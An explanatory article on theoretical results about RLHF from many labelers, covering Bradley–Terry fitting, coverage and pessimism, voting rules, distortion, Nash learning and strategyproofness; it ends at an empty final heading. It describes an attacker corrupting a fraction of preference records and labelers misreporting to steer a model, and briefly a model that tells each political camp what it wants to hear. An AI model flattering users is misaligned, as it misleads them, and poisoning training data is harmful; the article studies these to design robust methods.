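# What Debmalya Mandal's results imply for aligning AI to many people's feedback

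## Learning from many people's comparisons

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI system on people's judgments of which of two outputs is better. Developers use it when they cannot write down what they want as a formula. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a designer supplies a reward function, a rule that gives a number to each thing the system does, and the system learns by trial and error to maximize its reward. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues, 2023) describes failures of this method in which some agents chased intermediate rewards without ever reaching the goal and others quit a game early to avoid losing points. Someone who cannot specify good behavior for a household robot can still watch two attempts and pick the better one. Two research groups independently proposed learning from such comparisons in 2011,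 and the approach later became a standard way of turning language models into assistants.

Debmalya Mandal is an assistant professor of computer science at the University of Warwick. He has a doctorate from Harvard and did postdoctoral work at Columbia and the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems. On his Warwick page, he asks how to align or incentivize large AI systems to achieve desirable outcomes, and how to design reinforcement learning under performativity, where deploying a system changes the world it acts in. He and various co-authors have proved theorems about what a learner can guarantee when people disagree or misreport, when someone tampers with the data, or when the environment reacts to the deployed system.

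### From comparisons to a trained policy

The process usually starts with a language model that has learned to predict text and has then been trained on example answers. People next compare pairs of its outputs. *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback* (Zeng, Viano and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a student who asks how to answer a professor's email about a late assignment. One answer is to apologize, explain the delay and name a new date, and the other is to tell the professor that you were busy. A person called a labeler reads both and marks the better one.

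The second step turns these choices into a reward. Developers commonly assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which each output has a hidden reward r and the chance of preferring output A to output B is

P(A over B) = exp(r(A)) / (exp(r(A)) + exp(r(B))) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(A) − r(B)))).

When the two rewards are equal, the labeler has a 50% chance of choosing A. That chance rises to 73% if A's reward is higher by 1, and to 95% if it is higher by 3. One way to read the formula is that the labeler perceives each reward with some random error and picks whichever looks higher. Only the difference between the rewards matters. Adding ten to both changes nothing, so you can't learn the absolute level of a reward from comparisons alone.

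To prove anything, researchers also have to restrict what kind of function r can be. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025), including Mandal, assume that the reward is linear, meaning it is a weighted sum of d known features φ of an output, r = θ₁φ₁ + … + θ_dφ_d. The weights θ differ between people. Suppose the features are politeness and brevity, each scored from 0 to 1. The polite answer to the student scores 0.9 for politeness and 0.3 for brevity, and the curt one scores 0.1 and 0.9. A labeler with weights 2 and 1 gives the polite answer a reward of 2 × 0.9 + 1 × 0.3 = 2.1. The table adds a second labeler who cares more about brevity.

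| | Reward of polite answer | Reward of curt answer | Chance of picking the polite one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1 (weights 2 and 1) | 2.1 | 1.1 | 73% |
| Labeler 2 (weights 1 and 2) | 1.5 | 1.9 | 40% |
| Average | 1.8 | 1.5 | 57% |

Most reward models used in practice are large neural networks, so assuming a linear reward is a simplification. Kleine Buening and colleagues leave nonlinear rewards to future work.

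Nobody observes the weights directly, so the fitting procedure finds the weights that make the recorded choices most probable. This means minimizing the sum, over all comparisons, of log(1 + exp(−(r(winner) − r(loser)))). A pair adds 0.31 to the sum if the fitted reward puts the winner ahead by 1, and 1.31 if it puts the loser ahead by 1.

The last step trains a policy against the fitted reward. A policy is the rule a trained system uses to choose its outputs or actions. For a language model, it is the probability of each possible response to each prompt. Training raises the expected reward, usually with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, give the ideal result: the new probability of a response is proportional to its old probability times exp(βr), where r is the response's fitted reward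 and β sets how strongly training favors higher reward. If one response's reward is 1 higher than another's, training multiplies its odds against the other by 2.7 when β is 1 and by 148 when β is 5, so a small error in the fitted reward can become a large change in behavior. Some methods, such as direct preference optimization, skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the comparisons.

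It is hard to tell from outside how much the training of leading models still relies on human comparisons, because developers now also use AI-generated feedback and written principles. In its June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5, Anthropic says that post-training aims at the values in a document called Claude's constitution, and that the training material includes synthetic data from other models. Anthropic also engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection", presumably the kind of choice described above. So human preference data still help to improve at least one leading family of models, though Anthropic doesn't give the proportion there. In its *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), OpenAI lists user interactions with products such as ChatGPT, data made by its vendors and by experienced professionals, and synthetic data from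 earlier GPT models, but does not mention preference comparisons. In its safety overview for the same model, OpenAI attributes alignment gains partly to "grading during reinforcement learning", without stating whether people or models do the grading. Written principles don't remove disagreement either, because a constitution is itself the product of combining people's views about which principles to adopt, as Halpern and colleagues point out.

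### What a fixed dataset can support

Now let there be k labelers, each of whom makes n comparisons and has weights of their own. Write J_i(π) for the average reward that labeler i receives from policy π. Kleine Buening and colleagues define social welfare as the average over labelers:

W(π) = (J₁(π) + … + J_k(π)) / k.

The suboptimality of a learned policy is the welfare of the best policy minus the welfare of the learned one. In the table, a policy that always gives the polite answer has welfare 1.8 and one that always gives the curt answer has 1.5. If these were the only two policies, the curt policy's suboptimality would be 0.3. Most of the RLHF theorems in Mandal's work bound this number from above or below. The definition assumes that the labelers represent the population the system is for. If they don't, a policy could have zero suboptimality and still serve everyone outside the labeling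 pool badly. Where a paper assumes one true reward, suboptimality is the reward lost relative to the best policy or to some chosen target.

Mandal's RLHF papers study offline learning, where all the comparisons are collected before learning begins. This lets developers reuse old data and avoid trying out bad policies on real people, but they cannot collect new comparisons during learning to fill gaps in the data. If nobody compared a long answer with a short one, more computation will not reveal how much people care about length.

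Coverage is how well the comparisons in a fixed dataset inform developers about the policies they might deploy. Suppose a labeler has judged 100 pairs of answers. In 99 of them the two answers differ only in politeness, by one point, and in the remaining pair they differ only in brevity, also by one point. Developers can then estimate the labeler's weight on politeness well but learn little about the weight on brevity. To quantify coverage, Kleine Buening and colleagues take the difference x between the features of the two answers in each pair and average the matrices xxᵀ into a matrix Σ. The coverage coefficient of a policy with average features v is √(vᵀΣ⁻¹v), and a small coefficient means good coverage. In the example, Σ has 0.99 and 0.01 on its diagonal. A policy with v = (1, 0), all politeness, has a coefficient of about 1, while one with v = (0, 1), all brevity, has a coefficient of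 10.

The uncertainty about a policy's reward is roughly its coefficient times √(d/n). The brief policy's reward is therefore ten times as uncertain as the polite one's, and estimating it as precisely would take a hundred times as many comparisons with the same mix of pairs. Coverage depends only on which pairs a labeler saw, not on the answers, so a labeler cannot change it by misreporting.

Later bounds use two versions of the idea. Uniform coverage requires the data to be informative about every policy, and its coefficient is the largest coefficient of any policy. Coverage of the optimal policy is a much weaker condition because it concerns only the policy with the highest welfare. Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, call uniform coverage a strong assumption, since the outputs in an existing dataset may not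 span all the features.

Uneven coverage makes it risky to maximize the fitted reward. Among many candidate policies, the one with the highest estimated reward is often one whose reward is overestimated, and the largest overestimates occur where data are sparse. The usual remedy is pessimism. The learner builds a confidence set around the fitted weights that contains the true weights with high probability, computes each policy's lowest reward over that set, and chooses the policy whose lowest reward is highest. For example, it would choose a policy with an estimated reward of 2.0 ± 0.2, whose worst case is 1.8, over one with an estimate of 2.5 ± 1.5, whose worst case is 1.0.

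The argument for pessimism is short, and it explains why coverage of the optimal policy is often enough. Suppose that the true weights do lie in the confidence set, and take a single labeler for simplicity. The true reward of the chosen policy is then at least its worst case. That worst case is at least as high as the optimal policy's worst case, or the learner would have chosen the optimal policy instead. And the optimal policy's worst case can fall below its true reward only by as much as the data leave that one policy uncertain. Putting the three steps together gives

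suboptimality ≤ 2 × (radius of the confidence set) × (coverage coefficient of the optimal policy),

where the radius shrinks in proportion to √((d + log(1/δ))/n) and δ is the accepted chance of failure. Bad policies can be as poorly covered as they like, since poor coverage only lowers their worst case. If the optimal policy itself is poorly covered, though, the bound becomes too loose to be of much use, and pessimism may well steer the learner away from the best option.

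### Four assumptions about clean data

The results so far assume the feedback is reliable. The standard guarantees depend on four assumptions about where the data come from and what happens after deployment. Between them, Mandal's papers drop all four, but no single paper does.

The first assumption is that labelers report honestly. Someone who wants a language model to favor a particular political narrative could mark preferences they do not hold. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that every labeler may misreport to pull the final policy towards their own interests.

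The guarantees also assume that the dataset accurately records the pairs people saw and the answers they gave. In their corruption paper, Mandal and colleagues let an attacker inspect the data and then alter up to a fraction ε of the records in any way, changing outputs as well as labels. With 10,000 comparisons and ε = 0.01, up to 100 records could be false, and the learner does not know which. Careless labeling can do similar damage.

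Standard RLHF fits a single reward to everyone's choices, which Halpern and colleagues say treats disagreement as noise around one true reward. If we pool equal numbers of comparisons from the two labelers in the table, the polite answer wins 57% of the time. A single Bradley–Terry model would fit this by giving the polite answer a reward about 0.27 higher. The pooled result looks like one person's weak, inconsistent preference for politeness, and nobody could tell from it that the second labeler leans the other way.

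Whether that matters depends on the labelers' role. Coyne (2026), in *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, accepts the noise view where labelers only extend the designers' judgment to new cases, because a labeler who departs from that judgment has made a mistake. The noise view is much harder to defend where labelers stand in for a population and help decide how a system should behave. *Efficient and Thrifty Voting by Any Means Necessary* (Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues, 2019) and *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting* (Mandal, Shah and Woodruff) are about elections rather than RLHF, and they do not assume a single true reward. They give each voter preferences of differing strength and study how much welfare a group loses when votes convey only part of that information. The strategyproofness paper brings a similar starting point into RLHF by giving each labeler separate weights.

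The remaining assumption, standard in reinforcement learning, is that rewards and the probabilities of moving from one situation to another stay the same whichever policy the developer deploys. *Performative Reinforcement Learning in Gradually Shifting Environments* (2024) uses the example of a chatbot or recommender system whose users may well adapt to it. If they do, comparisons collected before the launch describe people who have since changed. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022) lets both the rewards and the transition probabilities depend on the deployed policy. Its learner observes rewards directly instead of inferring them from comparisons, so applying its theorems to RLHF takes a further step.

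## When people disagree and comparisons hide how much they care

When developers pool comparisons from people who disagree and fit one reward to them, they are in effect using a voting rule called the Borda count. Halpern and colleagues prove that Bradley–Terry fitting ranks outputs by their Borda scores, provided that the data cover every pair and each output can take any reward. An output's Borda score is the chance that a random person prefers it to a randomly drawn alternative.

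Take the student's email again, with 100 labelers and three possible answers: a full apology, a short apology and a curt reply. Sixty labelers rank them in that order. The other forty like brevity and put the short apology first, the curt reply second and the full apology last. If every pair comes up equally often and people always pick the answer they rank higher, the results look like this:

| | Wins against full | Wins against short | Wins against curt | Borda score | Fitted reward |
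|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full apology | – | 60% | 60% | 60% | 0 |
| Short apology | 40% | – | 100% | 70% | 0.31 |
| Curt reply | 40% | 0% | – | 20% | −1.24 |

The short apology gets the highest reward, although 60% of labelers prefer the full one. Setting the derivative with respect to each reward to zero shows that, at the best fit, each output's predicted average win rate equals its actual one. The predicted rate rises with the reward, so the output that wins most often on average must have the highest reward. The rewards can still mispredict single pairs. Those in the table imply that 42% of people prefer the full apology to the short one, when 60% do.

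Borda scores favor answers that few people dislike. That may suit a shared assistant, though critics object that it rewards blandness. Adding near-copies of an answer can also change the scores. Suppose the data contain four almost identical wordings of the full apology, and labelers split evenly between them. Each wording now scores 54% and the short apology 52%, so the winner changes even though nobody has changed their opinion. Halpern and colleagues describe a remedy that gives less weight to outputs in crowded regions, but someone still has to decide when two outputs count as close.

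Many developers first replace the labels on each pair with the majority's choice. The rule then becomes Copeland's, which ranks outputs by how many pairwise majority contests they win, and the full apology comes first even without the extra wordings. This seemingly routine data cleaning can therefore decide whose preference prevails. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues argued in a 2024 position paper that social choice theory, the study of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions, should guide alignment when feedback is diverse. The Borda result supports their argument, since developers are using a voting rule even if they didn't deliberately choose one.

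### What a vote leaves out

A ranking doesn't show how strongly anyone feels. *Distortion in Social Choice Problems* (Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues, 2021) gives a simple example with two options, a and b. Half the voters prefer a and half prefer b, so a rule that uses only the votes could pick either. If a's supporters are nearly indifferent and value both options at about 1/2, while b's supporters value b at 1 and a at 0, then the average value is about 1/4 for a and 3/4 for b. Picking a would therefore give about a third of the welfare that picking b would.

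Distortion is the worst-case value of this ratio, the best achievable welfare divided by the welfare a rule achieves from limited information. A distortion of 1 means no loss. In the classic setting, voters rank m alternatives, and each voter's utilities are nonnegative and sum to 1. Anshelevich and colleagues report that in this setting the best deterministic rules have distortion of order m², Borda's distortion has no upper limit, and no randomized rule can do better than order √m.

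Mandal, Procaccia and colleagues (2019) studied how much distortion can be removed if the designer may also choose the question that voters answer. They measured the information in each vote in bits, the logarithm of the number of possible votes. Mandal and colleagues' 2020 follow-up, *Optimal Communication-Distortion Tradeoff in Voting*, determined how many bits a given distortion requires, up to logarithmic factors. To guarantee distortion D among m alternatives, each voter must send about m/D bits with deterministic elicitation and about m/D³ bits with randomized elicitation, where the question is chosen partly by chance. With 1,000 alternatives and a target distortion of 10, that is about 100 bits against about 1. The 1 is only a rough estimate, because naming one of 1,000 alternatives already takes 10 bits and the formula leaves out factors of that size.

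A simple scheme shows where m/D comes from. Each voter names their 100 favorite alternatives out of the 1,000 and gives a rough utility for each. Any alternative they leave out is worth at most 1/100 to them, because otherwise the 100 named ones would add up to more than 1. An alternative picked at random is worth 1/1,000 on average. So if the best alternative has average utility well above 1/100, most of that utility shows up in the reports, and the designer can find an alternative that is nearly as good. Otherwise, a random pick is worse than the best by a factor of only about 10. Since the designer can't be sure which case holds, they toss a coin to choose between the two methods, which worsens the result by at most another factor of 2 or so.

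A complete ranking of 1,000 alternatives takes about 8,500 bits, yet √m is about 32. Voters would send far more information and get a weaker guarantee, because a ranking records the order of their preferences but not the intensity. The most useful lesson of the two papers for anyone designing a feedback form is probably that the choice of question can matter more than the amount of information requested.

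Both papers assume that each voter's utilities sum to 1. This gives everyone the same total say, but it also means that a person with a great deal at stake counts no more than one who hardly cares. These voting results also don't carry over easily to language models, which can produce so many answers that m/D bits would be impractical to collect. Ge, Kehne and Vorobeychik (2026), in *Optimized Distortion in Linear Social Choice*, show that if utilities are linear in d known features, the best randomized rule has distortion of order √d however many answers there are. Their theorem assumes accurate rankings, and nonnegative, normalized weights and features.

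### The distortion of RLHF

Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang's *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) applied the concept of distortion to language models. They assume each person has their own utilities u between 0 and 1 and chooses according to a Bradley–Terry model with rewards ηu, where η measures how sharply choices follow utilities. The chance of preferring x to y is σ(η(u(x) − u(y))), with σ(t) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵗ) as before. When η is 5, someone who values x at 1 and y at 0 picks x 99.3% of the time.

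This kind of noise is useful because a person who barely prefers x will often pick y, so how often people choose an answer carries some information about how strongly they prefer it. But the probability of choosing x levels off as the preference for x grows, so strong preferences count for less than they should. Suppose η is 5. A fifth of the population values answer a at 1 and every other answer at 0, while the rest value a at 0 and every other answer at 0.1. In a comparison with any other answer, a wins with probability 0.2 × 0.993 + 0.8 × 0.378, or about 50%. All other pairs also split evenly. With one comparison per person, the data look like coin tosses and don't show which answer is a, even though a has welfare 0.2, which is 2.5 times the 0.08 of each other answer.

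Gölz and colleagues use a construction like this to prove that, with one comparison per person, every method has distortion of at least

(η/2) × (1 + e^(−η)) / (1 − e^(−η)),

when there are many possible outputs. The formula gives 1.08 for η = 1, 2.53 for η = 5 and about 5 for η = 10. For large η it is (1/2 + o(1))η, where o(1) stands for a term that shrinks to zero. More data of the same kind cannot reduce it.

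If nothing keeps the policy near its starting model, RLHF puts all its probability on the Borda winner, and Gölz and colleagues show that its distortion lies between about η and order η². In *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, Alipour and Goyal (2026) have since lowered the upper bound to twice the formula above for voters who submit full rankings, where all pairs count equally. In that case, Borda's distortion for large η is about η, twice the optimum.

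Nash learning from human feedback attains the optimum. It treats training as a game between two policies instead of using a single reward. Each policy produces an answer, and a random person picks the one they prefer. The method looks for a policy that no rival beats more than half the time. In the email example, the resulting policy would always choose the full apology, because a majority prefers it to each of the other two answers. When majorities form a cycle, with a beating b, b beating c and c beating a, the policy chooses randomly among the three.

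The proof takes only a few lines. For utilities between 0 and 1, a straight-line bound on the curve σ gives

P(x over y) − 1/2 ≤ η(L·u(x) − ℓ·u(y)), with L = 1/4 and ℓ = (σ(η) − 1/2)/η.

Now let x come from the Nash policy and y from the policy with the highest welfare, W*. The Nash policy wins at least half the time, so the left side averages to zero or more. Averaging the right side over people replaces utilities with welfare, so L·W(Nash) is at least ℓ·W*. The distortion is therefore at most L/ℓ, which equals the formula above.

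In practice, developers keep the policy close to its starting model, and Gölz and colleagues found that the distortion of RLHF can then grow exponentially in η. Their example has three answers. Nearly everyone loves c, likes a slightly and gets nothing from b, while a tiny minority wants only b. Almost all the comparisons are against c. Because of the minority, b beats c slightly more often than a does, so b gets a higher reward than a. But the starting model hardly ever produces c, and the limit on how far training may move the model prevents c from becoming common. That leaves a and b, and RLHF trains the model to produce b. With η = 10 and a minority of one person in 5,000, a has about 500 times the welfare of b. For Nash learning, the guaranteed limit on distortion stays at about 5.

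In *Distortion of AI Alignment Revisited* (2026), Oko, Ulichney and colleagues defend RLHF, tracing the exponential loss to a mismatch between the outputs people compared and those the starting model produces. They analyze RLHF with clipped rewards, which limits how extreme a fitted reward can be. In a representative range of penalty strengths, distortion grows like ηB, up to logarithmic factors. Here B bounds the logarithm of the ratio between an output's frequency in the comparisons and its frequency under the starting model. Without a mismatch, distortion is of order η, which is the best possible up to a constant. In their lay summary, they call the loss relatively moderate unless the mismatch is extreme.

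The two papers share an author, Nika Haghtalab, and their results are compatible. Gölz and colleagues allowed any amount of mismatch and left the matched case open. Which result matters more depends on where the comparisons come from. A developer who collects fresh comparisons between outputs of the model about to be trained should have a small B. One who reuses comparisons from an older model, as in the offline setting of Mandal's RLHF papers, may have a large B. Gölz and colleagues also show that the distortion of RLHF may have no limit, even for a fixed η, if the choice of one output in a pair depends on the other. They think this may be a problem for Chatbot Arena, a public leaderboard that ranks language models by the same kind of fit and shows new and highly ranked models more often.

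Nash learning has the advantage of keeping its guarantee in all these cases. But distortion measures how a method does on the worst possible population, so we can't use it to predict which method would do better on ordinary users.

### Unanimity and the value of a second question

The Borda result assumes that every output can have its own reward. Real reward models have to generalize across outputs, and this can make them violate even a basic requirement for voting rules, that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the preferred answer should get the higher reward. Halpern and colleagues report a theorem by Ge and co-authors (2024) showing that linear rewards can violate this requirement even when the data contain every person's choice on every pair.

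Suppose, for example, that 60% of people like flattery and 40% dislike it, while everyone cares a little about accuracy. In one pair, the first answer has one more point of flattery. In another, it has three more points of flattery and one more of accuracy. Flattery decides both pairs for everybody, so the first answer wins 60% of the time in each. A single linear Bradley–Terry reward that predicts 60% for one point of flattery predicts 77% for three. To predict 60% for both pairs, it must give accuracy a negative weight (−0.81, against +0.41 for flattery). Between two equally flattering answers, the fitted reward then favors the less accurate one, which nobody wants. The error comes from fitting one person's reward to a divided group, even though everyone answered honestly and without mistakes. Hollender and Kraiczy have extended the theorem to richer classes of reward function, so the problem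 isn't limited to linear rewards.

Asking each person a second question can recover some of the information that pooling loses. In the earlier example, a fifth of people wanted only answer a, yet every comparison came out even. If each person in that population compares a with b and then a with c, and their two answers are independent given their utilities, 31% will choose a both times. If everyone chose by coin toss, only 25% would. The difference shows that some people strongly prefer a. Halpern and colleagues cite two papers showing that, under mild structural conditions, two comparisons per person are enough to identify the whole distribution of voter types, while one is not.

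Developers could then maximize something other than average reward. An answer that gives everyone a utility of 2 has the same average welfare as one that gives half the people 3 and the other half 1. A developer who cares about equality would choose the first, but couldn't distinguish the two from single comparisons. Asking people to pick the best of three answers can also reveal more than asking them to choose between two, and so can measuring how long they take to answer.

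The extra questions help only if the training method links each person's answers. Standard RLHF and Nash learning pool everyone's answers, and the lower bound of Gölz and colleagues still applies to both however many comparisons each person makes. Recording which labeler gave each answer takes little effort, so it seems a sensible default even for developers who don't yet plan to use that information. But once how much labelers care affects the outcome, they have a reason to exaggerate it.

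### Serving more than one view

Researchers in pluralistic alignment, which aims to reflect differing human values instead of one presumed standard, often drop the single reward, most directly by training several reward models. Developers usually cluster labelers by demographics or by the pattern of their choices, then fit a reward model to each cluster. Halpern and colleagues describe how to skip the clusters and fit a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the population's. If 60% of people prefer one answer, about 60% of the models should score it higher. Both methods need the minority's labels, which a filter for outliers could delete.

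A system with several rewards can show several answers that cover the main views, or write a consensus statement. It can also sample one view at a time, so that its answers reflect the spread of opinion over many conversations. Personalization methods estimate a reward for each user. Few users supply enough comparisons to train a separate model, so these methods describe each person by a few numbers, such as weights on a shared set of rewards.

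Personalization can achieve higher welfare than any policy that treats everyone alike. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, consider two equally common types of user and two answers, where each type values its own favorite at 1 and the other answer at 0. Any policy that treats everyone alike has welfare 1/2, whichever voting rule is used to choose it, while a policy that gives each type its favorite has welfare 1.

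Brodkey and colleagues also give an algorithm that learns from one comparison per user and, with enough data, matches the optimal distortion bound in every group at once, even when the groups overlap. The amount of data it needs grows only logarithmically with the number of groups, but increases as the smallest group shrinks. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, simulating one comparison per person and measuring welfare on ratings held out from training. Distortion in the worst-off group averaged 1.08, compared with 1.28 for Nash learning. The worst-case advantage disappears when group membership carries no information about preferences.

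The coffee example favors personalization because one person's coffee doesn't affect anyone else. Halpern and colleagues relay the concern that personalized models may narrow people's information diet and reinforce the views they already hold. The welfare measure used here would not capture that harm, because it counts how much users value the answers they get. A model that tells each political camp what it wants to hear could score a perfect 1. Personalization therefore looks much safer for tone, length and taste than for contested facts or requests that affect other people. For contested questions, a slate seems the better choice, since users at least see the answers that others would have preferred.

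## When labelers misreport to steer the model

A labeler can benefit from misreporting even when there are only two labelers and two possible outputs. In an example from Kleine Buening and colleagues, output a has features (1/2, 1/2) and output b has features (3/4, 0). Labeler 1 has weights (1, 0), so only the first feature matters to them, while labeler 2 has weights (0, 1). The developer estimates each labeler's weights and picks the output with the higher average reward. If both labelers answer honestly, the developer picks output a. Labeler 1 prefers output b, and can get it by answering as if they disliked the second feature, with weights (1, −1).

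| | Output a | Output b |
|---|---|---|
| Labeler 1's true reward | 1/2 | 3/4 |
| Labeler 2's true reward | 1/2 | 0 |
| True average | 1/2 | 3/8 |
| Labeler 1's reward according to the false report | 0 | 3/4 |
| Average that the developer computes from the false report | 1/4 | 3/8 |

Labeler 1 gains 1/4, labeler 2 loses 1/2, and average welfare falls from 1/2 to 3/8. The lie is hard to detect because labeler 1 chooses just as someone who sincerely disliked the second feature would. If two outputs differed only by one point of that feature, an honest labeler 1 would choose at random. To fake a weight of −1, they pick the output with less of it 73% of the time.

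A training method is strategyproof if no labeler can raise their own expected reward by answering according to false weights, whatever the others report. Kleine Buening and colleagues assume that labelers can't change single answers afterward, so that correcting an unlucky random choice doesn't count as manipulation.

The method in the example, Pessimistic Social Welfare, was designed for people who disagree, but it fails this test. So does MaxMin-RLHF, another such method, which maximizes the reward of the worst-off labeler. If we change labeler 2's weights to (1/2, 1/2), MaxMin-RLHF also picks a when both labelers are honest and b when labeler 1 reports (1, −1).

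One liar can do far more damage than this. Suppose 100 labelers each get a reward of about 0.01 from output a and nothing from output b. One more labeler gets nothing from a and 0.01 from b. Output b also scores almost 1 on a feature that nobody cares about. If the last labeler claims to care only about that feature, with a weight of 1, b's reported total comes out just above a's and the developer picks b. Welfare falls by 99%, and the same construction can bring the loss as close to 100% as you like. The loss is given as a percentage because the paper defines welfare as an average of rewards but the proof uses their sum, and the percentage is the same for both.

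The liar succeeds here because the honest labelers' weights are only a hundredth of the largest weight the method allows. If their weights were near the limit too, they would outvote the liar 100 to 1. A tighter limit could help, but to set it the developer would need to know how strongly people can reasonably feel.

### What strategyproofness can cost

Allan Gibbard and Mark Satterthwaite proved in the 1970s that if a deterministic voting rule can elect any of three or more alternatives, some voter can sometimes gain by misreporting their ranking, unless the rule is a dictatorship, in which one fixed voter always gets their favorite.

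Kleine Buening and colleagues extend this result to RLHF by turning any election into a training problem. Each alternative becomes an output with its own feature. Each labeler has a weight of 1 on their favorite, slightly less than 1 on their second choice and almost 0 on the rest. A strategyproof training method would then give a strategyproof voting rule, so the method must either follow one labeler or always choose from the same one or two outputs.

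Dictatorships and methods limited to two outputs can both produce outputs far worse than the best one. Suppose the dictator's favorite is worth almost nothing to everyone else, and the dictator's second choice is everyone else's favorite. With k labelers, the dictator's favorite has about 1/k of the welfare of the second choice. A method limited to two outputs does badly when nobody likes either of them. In the worst case, a strategyproof method therefore attains at most 1/k of the optimal welfare, or 1% with 100 labelers. Collecting more comparisons doesn't help, because this limit holds even if the developer knows everyone's weights exactly.

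Choosing a labeler at random and giving them their favorite can still produce far less welfare than the best policy. If 100 labelers each have a different favorite worth 1, and all value the same second choice at 0.99, the shared choice has welfare 0.99 and a random labeler's favorite has about 0.01. But when rewards can't be negative, this lottery achieves at least 1/k of the optimal welfare with k labelers, since each has a 1/k chance of getting at least what the best policy would give them.

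A strategyproof method doesn't lose this much on every problem. If all labelers agree, a dictatorship picks the best output. With only two possible outputs, a majority vote is strategyproof without making anyone a dictator. In the opening example, following labeler 2 gives the best output, and following labeler 1 gives three quarters of that output's welfare.

### Taking the median of separate fits

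To do better, Kleine Buening and colleagues restrict the problem and accept a small incentive to lie. They call their algorithm Pessimistic Median of MLEs, after the maximum likelihood estimates that the usual fitting procedure produces. It has four steps:

1. Fit weights to each labeler's comparisons separately.
2. Build a confidence set around each fit.
3. Take one candidate set of weights from each labeler's confidence set and compute the median for each feature. Repeat this for every possible combination of candidates.
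4. Score each policy by its lowest reward over all these medians, and deploy the policy with the highest score.

The median limits what exaggeration can achieve. Suppose five labelers have weights of −1, 0.2, 0.5, 1 and 2 on politeness. If the last one reports 200 instead of 2, the mean jumps from 0.54 to about 40, but the median stays at 0.5.

Taking the median of each weight isn't enough to prevent misreporting when there are several features. Suppose three labelers with weights (1, 0.4), (0.6, 1) and (0.5, −1) compare the two outputs from the opening example. The medians are (0.6, 0.4), so output a scores 0.5 and output b scores 0.45, and a wins. The first labeler slightly prefers b. If that labeler reports (1, 0) instead, the second median falls to 0 and b wins.

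Kleine Buening and colleagues rule this out by assuming that the average features of the available policies fill a hyperrectangle, a box with one dimension per feature. The developer can then combine any level of politeness with any level of brevity. The best policy sets each feature to its maximum if its weight is positive and to its minimum if its weight is negative, so labelers are in effect voting separately on whether each feature should be higher or lower. A labeler who wants more politeness gains nothing by overstating how much, and reporting a negative weight can only hurt them.

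This assumption lets the method avoid the 1/k bound. In the elections behind that bound, producing one output more often means producing the others less often, so the developer can't set the features independently. Many features of real answers conflict in the same way. An answer can't be both very detailed and very brief, and a model that helps with every request will help with harmful ones. The box assumption therefore looks unrealistic for some of the questions people disagree about most.

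Within the box, honesty would be the best strategy if the developer knew every labeler's weights. With limited data, the developer may be unsure whether a weight is positive or negative, and a labeler can reduce that risk by exaggerating. The most that labeler i can gain by lying is of order

κᵢ√(d/n),

up to logarithmic factors, where κᵢ is the uniform coverage coefficient of their comparisons. Four times as many comparisons halve the possible gain.

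Data that cover only the optimal policy would not be enough here, because different labelers' lies could lead to almost any policy. If honesty only has to be the best choice when the other labelers are honest, the data need only cover the policy that results when everyone is honest.

The formula also omits a constant that grows quickly with the size of the rewards, because when people almost always choose the same way, their choices reveal little about how strong the preference is. If rewards range from -3 to 3, the constant includes a factor of about 22, so keeping the same guarantee takes nearly 500 times as many comparisons.

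### Does welfare approach the optimum?

The guarantee on welfare has two parts. Up to constants and logarithms, suboptimality is at most

√(d/k) + κ*·k√(d/n),

where κ* is the coverage coefficient of the optimal policy for the labeler whose data cover it worst. The first term allows for the difference between the median and the mean of people's weights, and the second for errors in estimating them. The bound still holds if labelers exaggerate their weights without changing any signs, and Kleine Buening and colleagues show that a strategy can't be weakly dominant, meaning at least as good as any other whatever the rest report, if it flips a sign.

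With 1,000 labelers and 100 features, the second term falls to 1 only when n, the number of comparisons from each labeler, reaches k²d, or 100 million, ignoring constants and coverage. Adding labelers makes this term larger even if they all have the same weights, in which case pooling their comparisons would improve the estimate. The factor k appears because the proof adds up every labeler's error. But on any one feature, the median can't move further than the largest single error, so a sharper proof could probably reduce the factor.

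The first term has a more basic problem. Kleine Buening and colleagues conclude that the method converges to the optimal policy as labelers and comparisons increase, but this requires the median weight to approach the mean. A simple counterexample, which is not in their paper, has one feature that the developer can set anywhere from −1 to 1. Sixty percent of people have a weight of −1 and 40% have a weight of +2:

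mean weight = 0.6 × (−1) + 0.4 × 2 = +0.2, median weight = −1.

The best policy sets the feature to 1 and has welfare 0.2. With many labelers, the median method almost certainly sets it to −1 and has welfare −0.2. The suboptimality stays at 0.4 no matter how many more labelers and comparisons the developer adds.

The March 2025 preprint relies on a lemma that the median of k independently drawn weights is close to their mean if extreme weights are rare. Weights limited to −1 and +2 satisfy that condition. But the proof wrongly assumes that well under half of the weights lie more than a small distance to one side of the mean, and here 60% lie 1.2 below it. The abstract of Kleine Buening and colleagues' NeurIPS 2025 paper mentions only coverage as a condition for convergence, but better coverage wouldn't help in this example. The result would hold if the weights were distributed symmetrically.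 Because only signs matter inside the box, it would also be enough for each weight's mean and median to have the same sign.

Switching to another strategyproof method would not solve the problem, because without payments any such method must ignore how much people care, which brings back the distortion described in the previous section. Everyone with a positive weight on the single feature wants as much of it as possible, whether the weight is 0.1 or 2. If their reports led to different results, those who got less would copy the reports of those who got more. The result can therefore depend only on the signs of the weights. If the 60% instead had a weight of −2 and the 40% a weight of +1, the signs would be the same, but the mean would be −0.8 and the best policy would be the opposite one. A strategyproof method must choose the same policy for both populations, so it chooses the wrong one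 for at least one of them.

### Voting on each choice

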